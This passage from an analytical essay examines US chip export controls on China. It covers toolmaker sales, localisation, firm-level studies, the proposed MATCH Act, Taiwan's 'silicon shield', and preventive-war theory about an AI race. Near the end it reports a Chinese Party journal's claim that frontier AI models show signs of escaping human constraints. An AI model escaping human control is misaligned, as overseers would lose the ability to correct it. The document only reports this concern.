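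Company accounts also show some stockpiling. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that Chinese companies on the Entity List built up inventories if BIS still reviewed their licence applications case by case. Companies facing a presumption of denial did not show the same pattern, perhaps because they had less chance to buy.

But China's total tool imports rose 4% in 2025, to $51.1 billion, according to Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). If Chinese factories had mainly been buying early, they should have needed fewer tools by then. Stockpiling also adds to long-run capacity only if a later rule would have blocked the purchase. Otherwise the factory gets the same machine a year or two sooner, and the machine makes no chips until it is installed.

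American toolmakers did better under the new controls than they expected. In October 2022, Lam Research forecast that the controls would reduce its revenue the following year by $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to Caixin's *China Chip Gear Ban May Whack $2.5 Billion Off Lam's Revenue* (2022). China then accounted for 30% of Lam's business. According to McGuire, it accounted for roughly 40% of revenue at every major toolmaker by 2024. Chinese customers that could still buy tools seem to have more than made up for the lost sales to those that couldn't.

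Customs data record the country a machine ships from, so they understate how much China buys from American toolmakers. Silverado found that the share of China's tool imports coming from the United States fell from 23% in 2016 to 9% in 2025. That 9% is worth about $4.6 billion, but the three largest American toolmakers sold China more than $20 billion of tools in 2024. These companies must be supplying much of their Chinese business from factories outside the United States. Singapore was China's third-largest source of tools in 2025, ahead of the United States.

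### New customers for Chinese toolmakers

A new chipmaking tool needs months on a production line before its maker can find and fix the faults. A factory that tests one risks ruining its own wafers, and few Chinese factories saw a reason to take that risk while foreign tools were easy to buy. If the controls made factories more willing to test Chinese tools, Chinese toolmakers' sales should have risen quickly after 2022, especially for the types of tool that were already almost good enough.

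Chinese toolmakers held 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, according to CSIS. Their share is 40% in etching and thin-film deposition tools. One of them, Naura, reportedly provides 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre production.

The 35% figure for 2025 may be too high. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share rose from under a tenth in 2021 to just over a quarter in 2026, Hindustan Times reports. A jump from 25% to 35% in one year also looks steep given the trade data, which show that imports grew by 4% in 2025. If Chinese factories spent $75 on foreign tools and $25 on Chinese ones in 2024, they would have spent $78 on foreign tools in 2025. A 35% Chinese share would then require $42 of Chinese tools, so Chinese toolmakers would have had to increase their home sales by about two-thirds in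 a year.

Even Bernstein's lower estimate is a large change, and the controls probably caused much of it, since years of subsidies had achieved far less. But McGuire reports that the Chinese share had already more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, to 14%. SMIC was on the Entity List for most of that time, so this earlier growth may also be partly a response to American restrictions.

When a Chinese tool replaces a foreign one, however, the factory makes about the same number of wafers. American toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that their sales to China were still rising, but would have risen much more if Chinese factories had not been designing out American equipment. For mature chips, localisation mainly reduces how much a later American ban can slow the factories.

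### Cars, tariffs and the AI shortage

Electric cars use large numbers of mature chips, and China would have made more of those cars with or without chip controls. But Chinese carmakers don't have to buy their chips from Chinese factories, and the country still relies on imported microcontrollers. Growth in electric cars therefore explains China's rising demand for mature chips better than it explains China's rising share of production.

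Tariffs can explain very little of the growth, because Chinese foundries sell mainly to customers at home. The shortage caused by AI explains why mature-chip factories were full and their prices were rising in 2026, but it came too late to have caused the boom in factory construction in the early 2020s.

The October 2022 controls are unlikely to explain all of the 9.8% fall in China's output of integrated circuits that year, which CSIS describes as "following the imposition of export controls". The rules were in force for less than a quarter of the year. If output had matched the previous year's until the end of September, it would have had to fall by about 39% in the last quarter to bring the annual total down that far.

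The controls are very unlikely to have caused the 2022 fall, because they did not stop existing mature lines from running. SMIC shipped 6% more wafers in 2022 than in 2021. Its shipments fell by 17% in 2023, during the slump that followed the pandemic. Most of the 2022 fall must have happened before the controls began in October, and weak demand for electronics is a more likely cause.

### What studies of Chinese companies found

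Economists have tried to isolate the effect of export controls by comparing companies that the controls hit with similar companies that they missed:

effect = change at restricted companies − change at comparison companies

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a boom in demand. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the restrictions.

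*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an unusually good comparison group. In 2006 BIS proposed restricting sales to China of 77 categories of goods with military uses, then dropped 18 of them before issuing the rule in 2007. The paper compares Chinese companies that had been importing goods in the 59 restricted categories with companies that had imported only goods in the other 18.

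Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5% from their earlier average. Imports from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so other countries did not fill the gap. The affected companies then spent 49.1% more on research and development (R&D) and applied for 41.3% more patents. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods increased their applications for related patents more than fourfold.

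Those suppliers were in much the same position as Chinese toolmakers after 2022, so this is the best statistical support for the idea that controls help Chinese competitors. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the chip industry, because the response came mainly from companies that the state did not own, whereas state funds have invested heavily in China's foundries. Much work also remains between applying for a patent and having a working factory.

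The Entity List seems to have done more damage. Albertson and colleagues compared 149 listed Chinese companies, from several industries, with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. Being listed reduced revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. Revenue fell fastest at electronics and computer companies. Listed companies' profits and solvency did not change significantly, so on average they shrank without going bankrupt.

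The sample includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing, so it misses any that collapsed quickly. If a listed company moved its business to a new, unlisted one, the data would show the lost revenue but not the new company's revenue. SMIC is also a very large exception to the average. Its revenue grew by 72% between 2021 and 2025, after its listing.

Studies disagree about whether companies do more research after being put on the US Entity List. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, studied companies on China's domestic stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that being put on the list raised both patent applications and R&D. Hayakawa and Yang studied nearly the same years and found no significant change in R&D spending.

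Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure R&D. Several earlier studies divided R&D by total assets, and Hayakawa and Yang found that listed companies' assets fell. If a company keeps spending 10 million yuan on R&D while its assets shrink from 100 million to 80 million, its ratio rises from 10% to 12.5%. Hayakawa and Yang also cite a study that found fewer patents at companies listed between 2013 and 2019.

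Patents by technology field show no clear surge either. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared fields Washington had restricted with fields it had not. American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12% to 40% in the restricted fields. Chinese applicants' filings abroad also fell, but their filings in China did not fall significantly, which suggests they kept up their research without much help from American companies.

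None of these studies measures mature-chip production. Formal models do not answer the question either, because they tend to leave out the response that critics worry about. Liu and colleagues discuss a 2024 model by Kooi in which governments use export controls to make an adversary less resilient. They argue that such models should allow for the target becoming more resilient by innovating.

*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a much more extreme policy, in which the United States and China stop trading chips. In the model, American companies lose $77 billion of sales in the first year, but mainland Chinese companies gain only $9 billion. Most of the lost sales go to South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan. Although the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which published the study, opposes broad controls, its model suggests that other foreign suppliers would benefit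 more than Chinese ones at first. The estimate covers only the first year, so it does not measure how much Chinese companies would learn later.

### Limiting tools across the whole country

McGuire, who blames gaps in the restrictions for the growth in mature chips, points out that almost 60% of the mature-chip factories that opened worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China. The Chinese factories relied heavily on legally bought foreign tools. A factory with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no finer than 90 nanometres, which first went on sale in 2004. Foreign toolmakers therefore still have a lot of influence over how fast China can expand production.

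Controls on particular factories have been a poor use of that influence, because American companies lost sales while the Chinese factories bought their tools from other countries. McGuire cites a congressional investigation which found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50%.

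McGuire proposes a countrywide ban on 300-millimetre tools, together with a ban on every DUV lithography machine. Older lines that use smaller wafers could still expand, but China is adding few of them.

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, is narrower. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, an amendment removed a type of etching tool from the bill's proposed countrywide ban, leaving only immersion DUV machines. The bill also names SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. All their factories and affiliates would face a presumption of denial for equipment, spare parts and technical support.

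For mature chips, the list of companies may matter more than the countrywide ban. An unlisted foundry such as Nexchip could still buy most of the other tools it needs. Hua Hong and SMIC, which can still seek licences for mature equipment, would find it very hard to equip even their oldest lines.

The Act gives Washington 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls, and up to 90 more in some circumstances. If they refuse, the Commerce Department would have to apply American law to their companies' tools through the foreign direct product rule.

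Congress had not passed the Act as of early December 2026, but was close to doing so. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. House and Senate leaders had already approved this, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In one concession to toolmakers, negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that ASML and others get American permission.

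### Objections from allies and toolmakers

The Dutch government is trying to stop the Act, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing on November 25. The European Commission has also asked Washington to drop it. Part of the objection is that the US would use its own law to decide what a Dutch company may sell. Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said, "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," referring to the town where ASML has its headquarters.

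IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Toolmakers argue that Chinese revenue pays for the research that keeps them ahead. The evidence so far gives that argument little support. A study described in CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found that recent controls had no impact on innovation, but those controls left most sales to China in place, so they are a weak test of what a much broader ban would do.

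Customers outside China could also suffer. Mature chips were already scarce in 2026, and Hindustan Times warns that China could not expand its 28-nanometre production without new DUV machines. Its estimate that China makes two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips is about double other counts. The newspaper also expects less relief from high memory prices, because Chinese factories use the same machines to make older memory chips. The slower growth that McGuire welcomes would hurt carmakers short of mature chips until someone else built the factories.

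ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, predicts that the Act would speed up China's own toolmakers. The experience since 2022 suggests that it would. Whether the ban would then defeat itself depends on how much faster they grew. Suppose Chinese factories buy 75 foreign tools and 25 Chinese ones a year, and a ban takes away 30 of the foreign ones. Suppose also that purchases of Chinese tools would have grown by 15% a year without the ban but grow by 30% with it. In year t, the ban leads to this many extra Chinese tools:

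extra tools = 25 × (1.30^t − 1.15^t)

The result is about 4 in the first year, 28 in the fourth and 43 in the fifth. From the fifth year on, China would add more tools annually than it would have without the ban, and in the seventh it would have made up the whole shortfall. These numbers are only an illustration, but someone who expects the contest over AI to be decided within a few years could agree with Dassen and still want the ban.

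The example also assumes that Chinese tools can do the same job. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, many Chinese etching and deposition tools nearly can. China is much further behind in immersion lithography. Shanghai's Aishengna plans to make about 20 immersion machines in 2027, less than a quarter of the number China bought from ASML in 2024.

By one estimate, China already has at least 340 DUV machines, so the effect of the Act would depend heavily on whether those keep working. Some experts think the machines would all stop within a year if foreign companies withdrew their support. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers who maintain them are Chinese and could take jobs with the chip factories. Hindustan Times quotes a lithography specialist who expects Aishengna to hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn how they work.

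Spare parts would be harder to replace than engineers. A DUV machine periodically needs a new laser, usually from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Japan's Gigaphoton. According to ChinaTalk, the bill is unclear on whether those companies could keep delivering. If they couldn't, factories might turn to the Chinese supplier Beijing RSLaser or to unauthorised copies.

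## Whether losing access to Taiwan's chips makes war cheaper for Beijing

The restrictions have probably slightly reduced what Beijing would lose by attacking Taiwan, because China now has less access to advanced chips. The effect looks small, since China still gets about a third of its imported chips from the island and a war would harm it far more in other ways.

The silicon shield is the idea that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs the island's chips, and that China holds back because it needs them too. Asia Times attributes the term to a 2000 article by the journalist Craig Addison, who expected Washington to protect Taiwan's electronics as it had protected Kuwait's oil in 1991. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, popularised the idea in 2021. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes Taiwan as still betting that its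 technology, which now includes drones as well as chips, can deter Beijing.

### America's need for the chips

Export controls on China do not reduce America's need for Taiwan's chips, though new factories in Arizona eventually may. The controls are therefore relevant mainly to the claim that China refrains from attacking Taiwan because it needs the island's chips.

Some American analysts argue that chips are not a reason to fight. McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, a paper for the think tank Defense Priorities, cites an industry estimate that a one-year halt at Taiwan's foundries would cost electronics makers worldwide $490 billion in revenue. McCallion also cites a RAND study which estimates that a year of severe war with China would shrink the American economy by 5% to 10%, which is at least $1.5 trillion at the economy's present size. Goldstein (2026),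 in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, also argues that protecting TSMC's factories cannot justify American intervention.

Washington has reasons besides chips to defend Taiwan. Chien-Huei Wu, a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, told the news site Domino Theory that America's interest is in keeping its global leadership. If China took the island, it would directly confront Japan, an American treaty ally. So Beijing could not count on the United States staying out, even if American companies had another source of chips.

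### How the restrictions reduce what China has to lose

The threat of losing Taiwan's chips can deter Beijing only while China still receives them. In December 2022, two months after the first broad controls, a commentary in Project Syndicate warned that cutting China off completely from advanced chips could leave it "with nothing to lose by invading". *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) makes the argument in more detail. McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, expects that the more of Taiwan's chips Washington has already withheld from China in peacetime, the smaller the shock of losing them in a war would be.

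The cost at issue is a difference:

chip cost of war = value of the chips China has in peace − value of those it would have in war

The restrictions can shrink the difference between what China's chip supply is worth in peace and in war. They block sales in peacetime, and they push China to develop substitutes it could keep using in a war. Suppose the chips available to China are worth 100 in peace and 40 in war, so it would lose 60 by fighting. If the restrictions cut the peacetime value to 90 and new Chinese production raises the wartime value to 45, the loss from fighting falls by a quarter, to 45, although China is worse off in peace.

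Pham and Scholten (2026) similarly argue in *The Chain of Peace* that each country's efforts to protect itself, such as trade restrictions and subsidies for American factories, weaken the mutual dependence that discourages war. They concede that this depends on when the danger comes, and they assume that the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who thinks the next few years are the most dangerous could reasonably prefer to keep China's technology behind for now.

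Lifting the controls might not restore the deterrent to war that they removed. Pham and Scholten cite the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade discourages war only when leaders expect it to continue. According to Bresnick, Beijing expects that Washington could cut off its chips at any time, and a temporary pause in the controls would not change this. The argument that the controls weakened the deterrent is therefore a better reason not to have imposed them than to lift them now.

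### Weighing the gain from war against the cost

A simple comparison shows how much the chip cost could matter. Beijing has reason to attack if:

p × G > W + C

Here p is the chance of success and G is the value Beijing puts on controlling Taiwan. W is all the harm Beijing would suffer from war apart from losing chips, including lost lives, ships and trade, sanctions, and the danger to the Communist Party if the war goes badly. C is the harm from losing chips. The restrictions change the decision only if p × G − W, the gain left after subtracting the other harm, is smaller than C was before the restrictions but larger than C is after them.

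If Beijing values Taiwan at 100 and has a 50% chance of success, its expected gain from war is 50. Suppose the US restrictions reduce the harm to Beijing from losing access to Taiwan's chips from 10 to 7. The table shows the result for three levels of other harm from the war.

| Other costs | Net result with a chip cost of 10 | Net result with a chip cost of 7 | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
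| 80 | −40 | −37 | No, Beijing holds back either way |
| 42 | −2 | +1 | Yes |
| 20 | +20 | +23 | No, Beijing attacks either way |

The decision changes only when the other costs are between 40 and 43. These units are arbitrary, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much it values Taiwan. But published estimates give some idea of how the costs compare.

RAND put China's loss from a year of severe war with the United States at 25% to 35% of its GDP, or $5 trillion to $7 trillion for an economy of roughly $20 trillion. The estimate of $490 billion for a halt at Taiwan's foundries dates from 2021, when they had combined sales of $42 billion. TSMC alone sold about three times that in 2025, so a similar halt might now cost electronics makers about $1.4 trillion. If China bore a third of this and the restrictions had removed a quarter of China's share, they would have saved Beijing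 about $120 billion. That is around 2% of the cost of the war. (Lost revenue and lost GDP are different things, so this gives only the order of magnitude.)

American intervention matters more than the chip restrictions. If the other costs were 80 with the United States in the war and 40 without it, cutting the chance of intervention by about eight percentage points would lower Beijing's expected costs by as much as the restrictions do in the table. It would also improve Beijing's odds of success. Anything that made Beijing doubt America's willingness to fight could easily outweigh the effect of the chip controls.

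The comparison holds the chance of success and the value of Taiwan fixed, though the restrictions could affect both. Washington hopes that a Chinese military with fewer advanced chips would be less likely to win. But fear of falling behind in AI could make Beijing less willing to wait.

### Beijing's motives

Many Taiwanese specialists think chips have little to do with whether Beijing decides to invade. Wu told Domino Theory that China would invade out of nationalism or national pride, "not for TSMC". Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2023 that chips would neither cause an invasion nor prevent one ("China will not not invade Taiwan because of semiconductors"). Liu had a business reason to keep his company out of the dispute.

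Others think the shield once worked on China but no longer does. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, said the argument was more accurate in 2000, when China needed Taiwan's help to build its technology sector. Since then, China has lost access to many of TSMC's best chips. Kuanchu Chou, a doctoral researcher at National Chengchi University, said Beijing now wants self-sufficiency more than it wants the most advanced technology.

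McKinney answers that although China's motive for invading Taiwan is older than the chip industry, the expected harm from a war can still deter China. China has claimed Taiwan for more than 75 years without invading, because an invasion would have done China more harm than good. Losing access to Taiwan's chips is now part of that harm. This argument is correct, but it doesn't show that chips are a large part, and McKinney accepts that their effect is marginal and hard to measure.

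How much access to Taiwan's chips matters also depends on what Beijing would be reacting to. CFR's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* predicts that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the economic damage. Chips could matter more if Beijing were choosing when to attack without a crisis forcing it to act.

### What China still buys from Taiwan

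China imported $42.5 billion of chips from Taiwan in the first three months of 2026, or 33.2% of its chip imports, according to customs figures compiled by the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing (2026). In 2024 Domino Theory put the share at about 36%.

The two shares may not be comparable, because Chinese customs may have started recording where a chip's wafer was made instead of where the chip was packaged, which is often in Malaysia. In a single year, recorded imports from Malaysia fell by 86%, while those from the United States rose by 169% and those from the European Union more than tripled, which is faster than trade usually changes.

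China's imports from Taiwan rose by 37% in dollars over the year. Higher memory prices probably account for part of that increase. China's spending on imported memory from all countries rose by 173%, while spending on processors and controllers rose by less than 4%.

Taiwan has become less dependent on Chinese customers. China and Hong Kong bought an average of 57% of Taiwan's exports of chips and data-processing units between 2017 and 2022, but only 30.9% in 2025, according to the chart site Voronoi. The American share rose from 4% to 29.7%. The drop in China's share is a poor measure of how much China needs Taiwan's chips, because the share would have fallen even if Chinese purchases had held steady, once American companies began buying so much AI hardware.

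The restrictions seem to have removed a fairly small part of the trade. In early 2026, China was buying Taiwanese chips at a rate of about $170 billion a year. The two million H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by January would have cost another $54 billion. If they had all arrived within a year, the total would have been about $224 billion, so their absence cut it by roughly a quarter. That probably exaggerates the effect of American policy, because Beijing itself kept out many of the H200s that Washington had licensed. But Chinese leaders may care more about AI chips than their price suggests.

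The US rule of November 2026 could reduce the trade further by limiting what Chinese designers can order from TSMC. But Chinese manufacturers can still buy finished phone and computer processors from foreign designers, and TSMC makes many of those processors.

China's own factories would replace only some of the chips it lost access to in a war. They could keep making mature chips for cars, appliances and most weapons, but TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) forecast that chip production in China, including at foreign-owned plants, would equal only 18% of the country's $183 billion chip market in 2025.

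China could not make up the shortfall by keeping its exports at home, because a factory that runs out of laptop processors cannot use power-management chips instead. The 179 billion chips China exported in the first half of 2026 were worth about a dollar each on average, according to Tom's Hardware's *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*, and memory prices had inflated that average. In the first quarter, China imported $46.7 billion of processors and controllers and exported only $16.1 billion.

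A war could also stop some of the Chinese factories, because most of their tools are foreign and the suppliers would probably stop sending parts and engineers. South Korea, Japan and the United States supplied another 43% of China's chip imports in early 2026, and they might join in sanctions. China therefore still has a lot of its chip supply to lose, even without Nvidia's best products, though much of that loss would depend on how other governments respond rather than on whether Taiwan's factories survive.

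### What captured factories would be worth

If China could take over TSMC's factories and run them, chips would be a reason to invade. A few Chinese commentators have proposed seizing the factories. In June 2022 Chen Wenling, a prominent economist, said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. As McCallion reports it, Chen was describing a response to sanctions, not recommending a war to get the factories.

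Running captured chip factories would be very difficult. In 2021 a US congressional commission warned that shutting down a chip factory without preparation damages its equipment, and that repairs could take months or years. Many of the engineers might flee or refuse to work. TSMC also needs Japanese chemicals, mostly American design software, and ASML's EUV machines, which depend on German lasers and optics. McCallion cites an industry count of at least 50 points in the chip supply chain where production is heavily concentrated in one region, the vast majority of them in the United States or allied countries.

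TSMC would also lose its customers if China took control of it. Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, points out in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023) that a foundry depends on its clients' trust because they have to share their designs with it. Nvidia and Apple would not send new designs to TSMC under Chinese control, and the US government would not let them.

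ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the EUV machines remotely. McKinney doubts this would work reliably in a war. Taiwan's internet runs through 15 undersea cables, which China could cut before an invasion, and its satellite links were inadequate in 2024. In 2021, McKinney and a colleague, Peter Harris, proposed that Taiwan itself threaten to destroy the machinery if China invaded. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, objected that losing TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replies that an invasion would already have caused enormous damage, and that the threat deters China only if it believes it would never get working factories.

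McKinney disagrees with the other analysts mainly about how long captured factories would be useless without foreign support. The others are probably right about the first few years, but McKinney thinks Chinese engineers would eventually find workable substitutes, as they did when SMIC made 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines. Even if the captured machines never printed another wafer, they might help China because its engineers could take them apart. China's EUV prototype already uses parts from old ASML machines, and Taiwan has many complete modern ones.

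Taiwan's chip factories would be a distant and uncertain reward for starting a war. China would want them more if it could not build its own, as McKinney warns. But the foreign controls that stop China from building such factories would also make captured ones harder to run.

### Controlling the output with a blockade

China might not need to capture the factories. In *Silicon Hegemon*, Collins and Erickson (2023) ask whether China could take over Taiwan's chip industry without invading. It might try a blockade. China practised for one in August 2022, when it fired missiles near Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island.

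Under a blockade, TSMC's engineers and machines would stay where they were. Beijing would use ships and aircraft to control which cargoes came in, including fuel for power stations and chemicals for the factories, and which chips went out. It could let the factories run while it held up shipments to the United States, or demand that TSMC accept orders from Chinese companies. It would have to control air traffic as well as shipping, because most advanced chips leave by plane.

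Foreign suppliers could still stop Taiwan's chip factories by refusing to send parts and materials. Cutting off supplies would be an easy choice after an invasion, since the chips would be going to China. It would be much harder during a partial blockade, because the factories would still be supplying American and European companies. Beijing could use suppliers' reluctance as leverage, even if it never got an AI chip.

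The blockade would also reduce China's own supply of chips. China could let shipments through to its own ports, but Taiwan could refuse to load them. Pham and Scholten argue that other countries would have strong reasons to retaliate against China's chip industry, and that the threat could deter a blockade if those countries made clear in advance what would trigger retaliation.

McCallion expects that if losing access to chips can deter China, China will wait until it is self-sufficient before trying a blockade or an invasion, and that if China is willing to fight the United States, chips will not stop it. This leaves out a limited blockade that Beijing hopes will not lead to war with the United States. It would have lower military costs, so chips would make up a larger share of the total. If a blockade has an expected gain of 20 and other costs of 12, a chip cost of 10 is nearly half the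 total cost, compared with a ninth in the first row of the table. Cutting the chip cost to 7 raises the net gain from −2 to +1. The argument that restrictions lower the cost of using force is therefore more plausible for a blockade than for an invasion, provided Beijing believes it can keep the United States out.

### Pottinger's plan to keep China dependent

Pottinger agrees that China's need for foreign chips could discourage a war, but proposes more export controls to preserve that need. Washington and its allies would keep selling China most chips, while keeping them out of its advanced weapons, supercomputers and surveillance systems. They would also restrict the tools and components that China needs to make its own chips, including mature ones. Pottinger compares the aim to stopping China from becoming OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters, without cutting off its oil.

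The proposal would ban sales of equipment for making logic chips between 16 and 28 nanometres and limit sales of DUV lithography machines. It could also cover parts Chinese toolmakers buy abroad. Naura, the largest of them, has bought parts from American, European and Japanese suppliers. McGuire proposes a similar ban on tools but also wants to keep advanced AI chips out of China.

Banning chip sales to China leaves it with less to lose in a war because it has fewer chips in peacetime, whereas banning tool sales keeps its potential loss high by limiting what it could make for itself during the war. Since 2022, American policy has restricted the best chips and left most tools for older ones on sale, which is mostly the reverse of what Pottinger recommends for mature chips.

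Even Pottinger expects only a modest effect. He thinks chips are unlikely to be a main reason for or against an invasion, and writes, "If there is a 'silicon shield' over Taiwan, Beijing does not yet fear it." He hopes Xi Jinping would be less confident about surviving the economic shock of a war if China still had to import most of its chips.

Localisation works against this plan. Xi has openly said he wants China to depend less on foreign technology and other countries to depend more on China. Beijing is unlikely to accept a policy meant to keep it vulnerable, and would have even more reason to support Chinese toolmakers. Pham and Scholten therefore recommend limiting controls to technology with direct military uses and setting clear conditions for ending them, so that China has less reason to replace foreign suppliers.

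Who is right depends on whether a ban on tools would slow Chinese factories more than it sped up Chinese toolmakers. Pottinger's plan would have been easier to carry out in 2023, before Chinese factories had bought so many of ASML's machines. Beijing would also have to believe that the chips would keep coming as long as it did not attack, and it has little reason to after four years of changing American rules.

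## Whether falling behind in AI gives Beijing a reason to strike

If Chinese leaders thought that American AI was about to leave China permanently weaker, they might attack Taiwan to cut off the chips that American AI companies depend on. The evidence from 2026 gives this idea limited support. Chinese officials do not talk as if they have lost the AI race, and an attack would leave the United States with all the chips it already has.

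Powers-Riggs and Bresnick set out the case in August 2025. It has five steps:

1. Advanced AI may decide which country is dominant, both militarily and economically.
2. The United States leads in AI because it has better chips, and nearly all of them come from Taiwan.
3. Chinese leaders may come to believe that they are falling behind for good.
4. Attacking Taiwan would slow American AI and give China time to catch up.
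5. This opportunity shrinks as TSMC builds factories in Arizona, so Beijing has a reason to act early.

They describe a risk and do not predict a war. They also point to a crowded political calendar. Xi Jinping has ordered the military to be ready to invade by 2027, a Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader, and the United States and Taiwan both hold presidential elections in 2028. As factors against a strike, they list China's weak economy, corruption in its armed forces, and the possibility that Beijing thinks talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks) is hype.

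### Why a declining power might fight early

In *When Trade Leads to War*, Copeland (2022) explains why trade does not always keep the peace. Trade makes a country richer and therefore stronger, but also vulnerable to being cut off. Leaders accept that vulnerability and behave cautiously when they expect trade to continue. If they instead expect to lose access to vital goods, they foresee economic and then military decline, and may see force as the way to prevent it.

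Copeland applied this to Taiwan in August 2022, arguing that China's hopes of catching up with the United States depended on the island's chips. Copeland advised Washington to assure Beijing that China would keep getting those chips, though not the Dutch machines for making them. Two months later, Washington began restricting China's access to the most advanced chips.

In Copeland's account, Beijing would attack to secure chips for itself. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add another motive, which is to keep chips from the United States. An attack would do that even if the captured factories never ran again.

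War is so destructive that both sides should prefer a bargain, even if one of them expects to decline. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon shows that bargaining can still fail when the two sides cannot trust each other to keep a deal, which is known as a commitment problem. Suppose Washington promised never to use superior AI to coerce China. Once it had that AI, it would have less reason to keep its word, and Beijing can foresee this now. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, meaning one fought to stop such a shift in power.

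Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of war to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. In a simplified form, war becomes unavoidable if:

(p₁ − p₂) × V > c₁ + c₂

Here p₁ is China's chance of winning a war now, p₂ is its chance later, and V is the value of what the two sides are fighting over. The costs of war are c₁ for China and c₂ for its opponents. The opponents' costs matter because the opponents would also give something up to avoid a war, so China could still get concessions from them later.

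Suppose the stakes are worth 100 and China's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 30% as American AI improved, a shift worth 20. If a war would do 40 in harm to China and 20 to its opponents, the total of 60 is far larger than the shift, and both sides can do better by bargaining. Even a fall from 50% to zero would be worth only 50, so no shift would be big enough to justify that war. A limited blockade that Beijing expected Washington not to resist might do only 15 in total harm, and a shift of 20 would then be enough to give Beijing a reason to act. But if Beijing saw only an even chance that the shift would happen, its expected value would be 10, less than the harm from the blockade, and waiting would be better.

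Some people expect AI to cause a much larger shift than this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers AI that could locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. If Beijing expected to face such AI, it might think its survival was at stake, which would greatly increase V. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of war before any country builds AI far beyond human ability.

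### How Beijing talks about advanced AI

Americans have given Beijing plenty of reason to take AI seriously. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's head of AI, wrote in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving", after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's Claude model. The Trump administration also prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, and BIS (2026) used it that month to describe the chips covered by its newly announced rule on remote access.

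Chinese official texts have also become more dramatic about AI. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, says AI is reshaping the international balance of power. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

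This supports the idea that Beijing sees AI as a source of power. But the catastrophe the essay describes is humans losing control of AI, which would threaten both countries, and it proposes international cooperation as the remedy. The essay does criticise repeated rounds of export controls, mainly for widening the gap between rich and poor countries and destroying trust.

Other official statements are similar. At a press conference covered by Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026), the Foreign Ministry called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". A later article on *Qiushi*'s website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), proposes starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* accuses some in Washington of using AI risk as a pretext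 for chip controls, but supports a safety framework shared by the two countries. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. China's published account of the meeting gives little detail.

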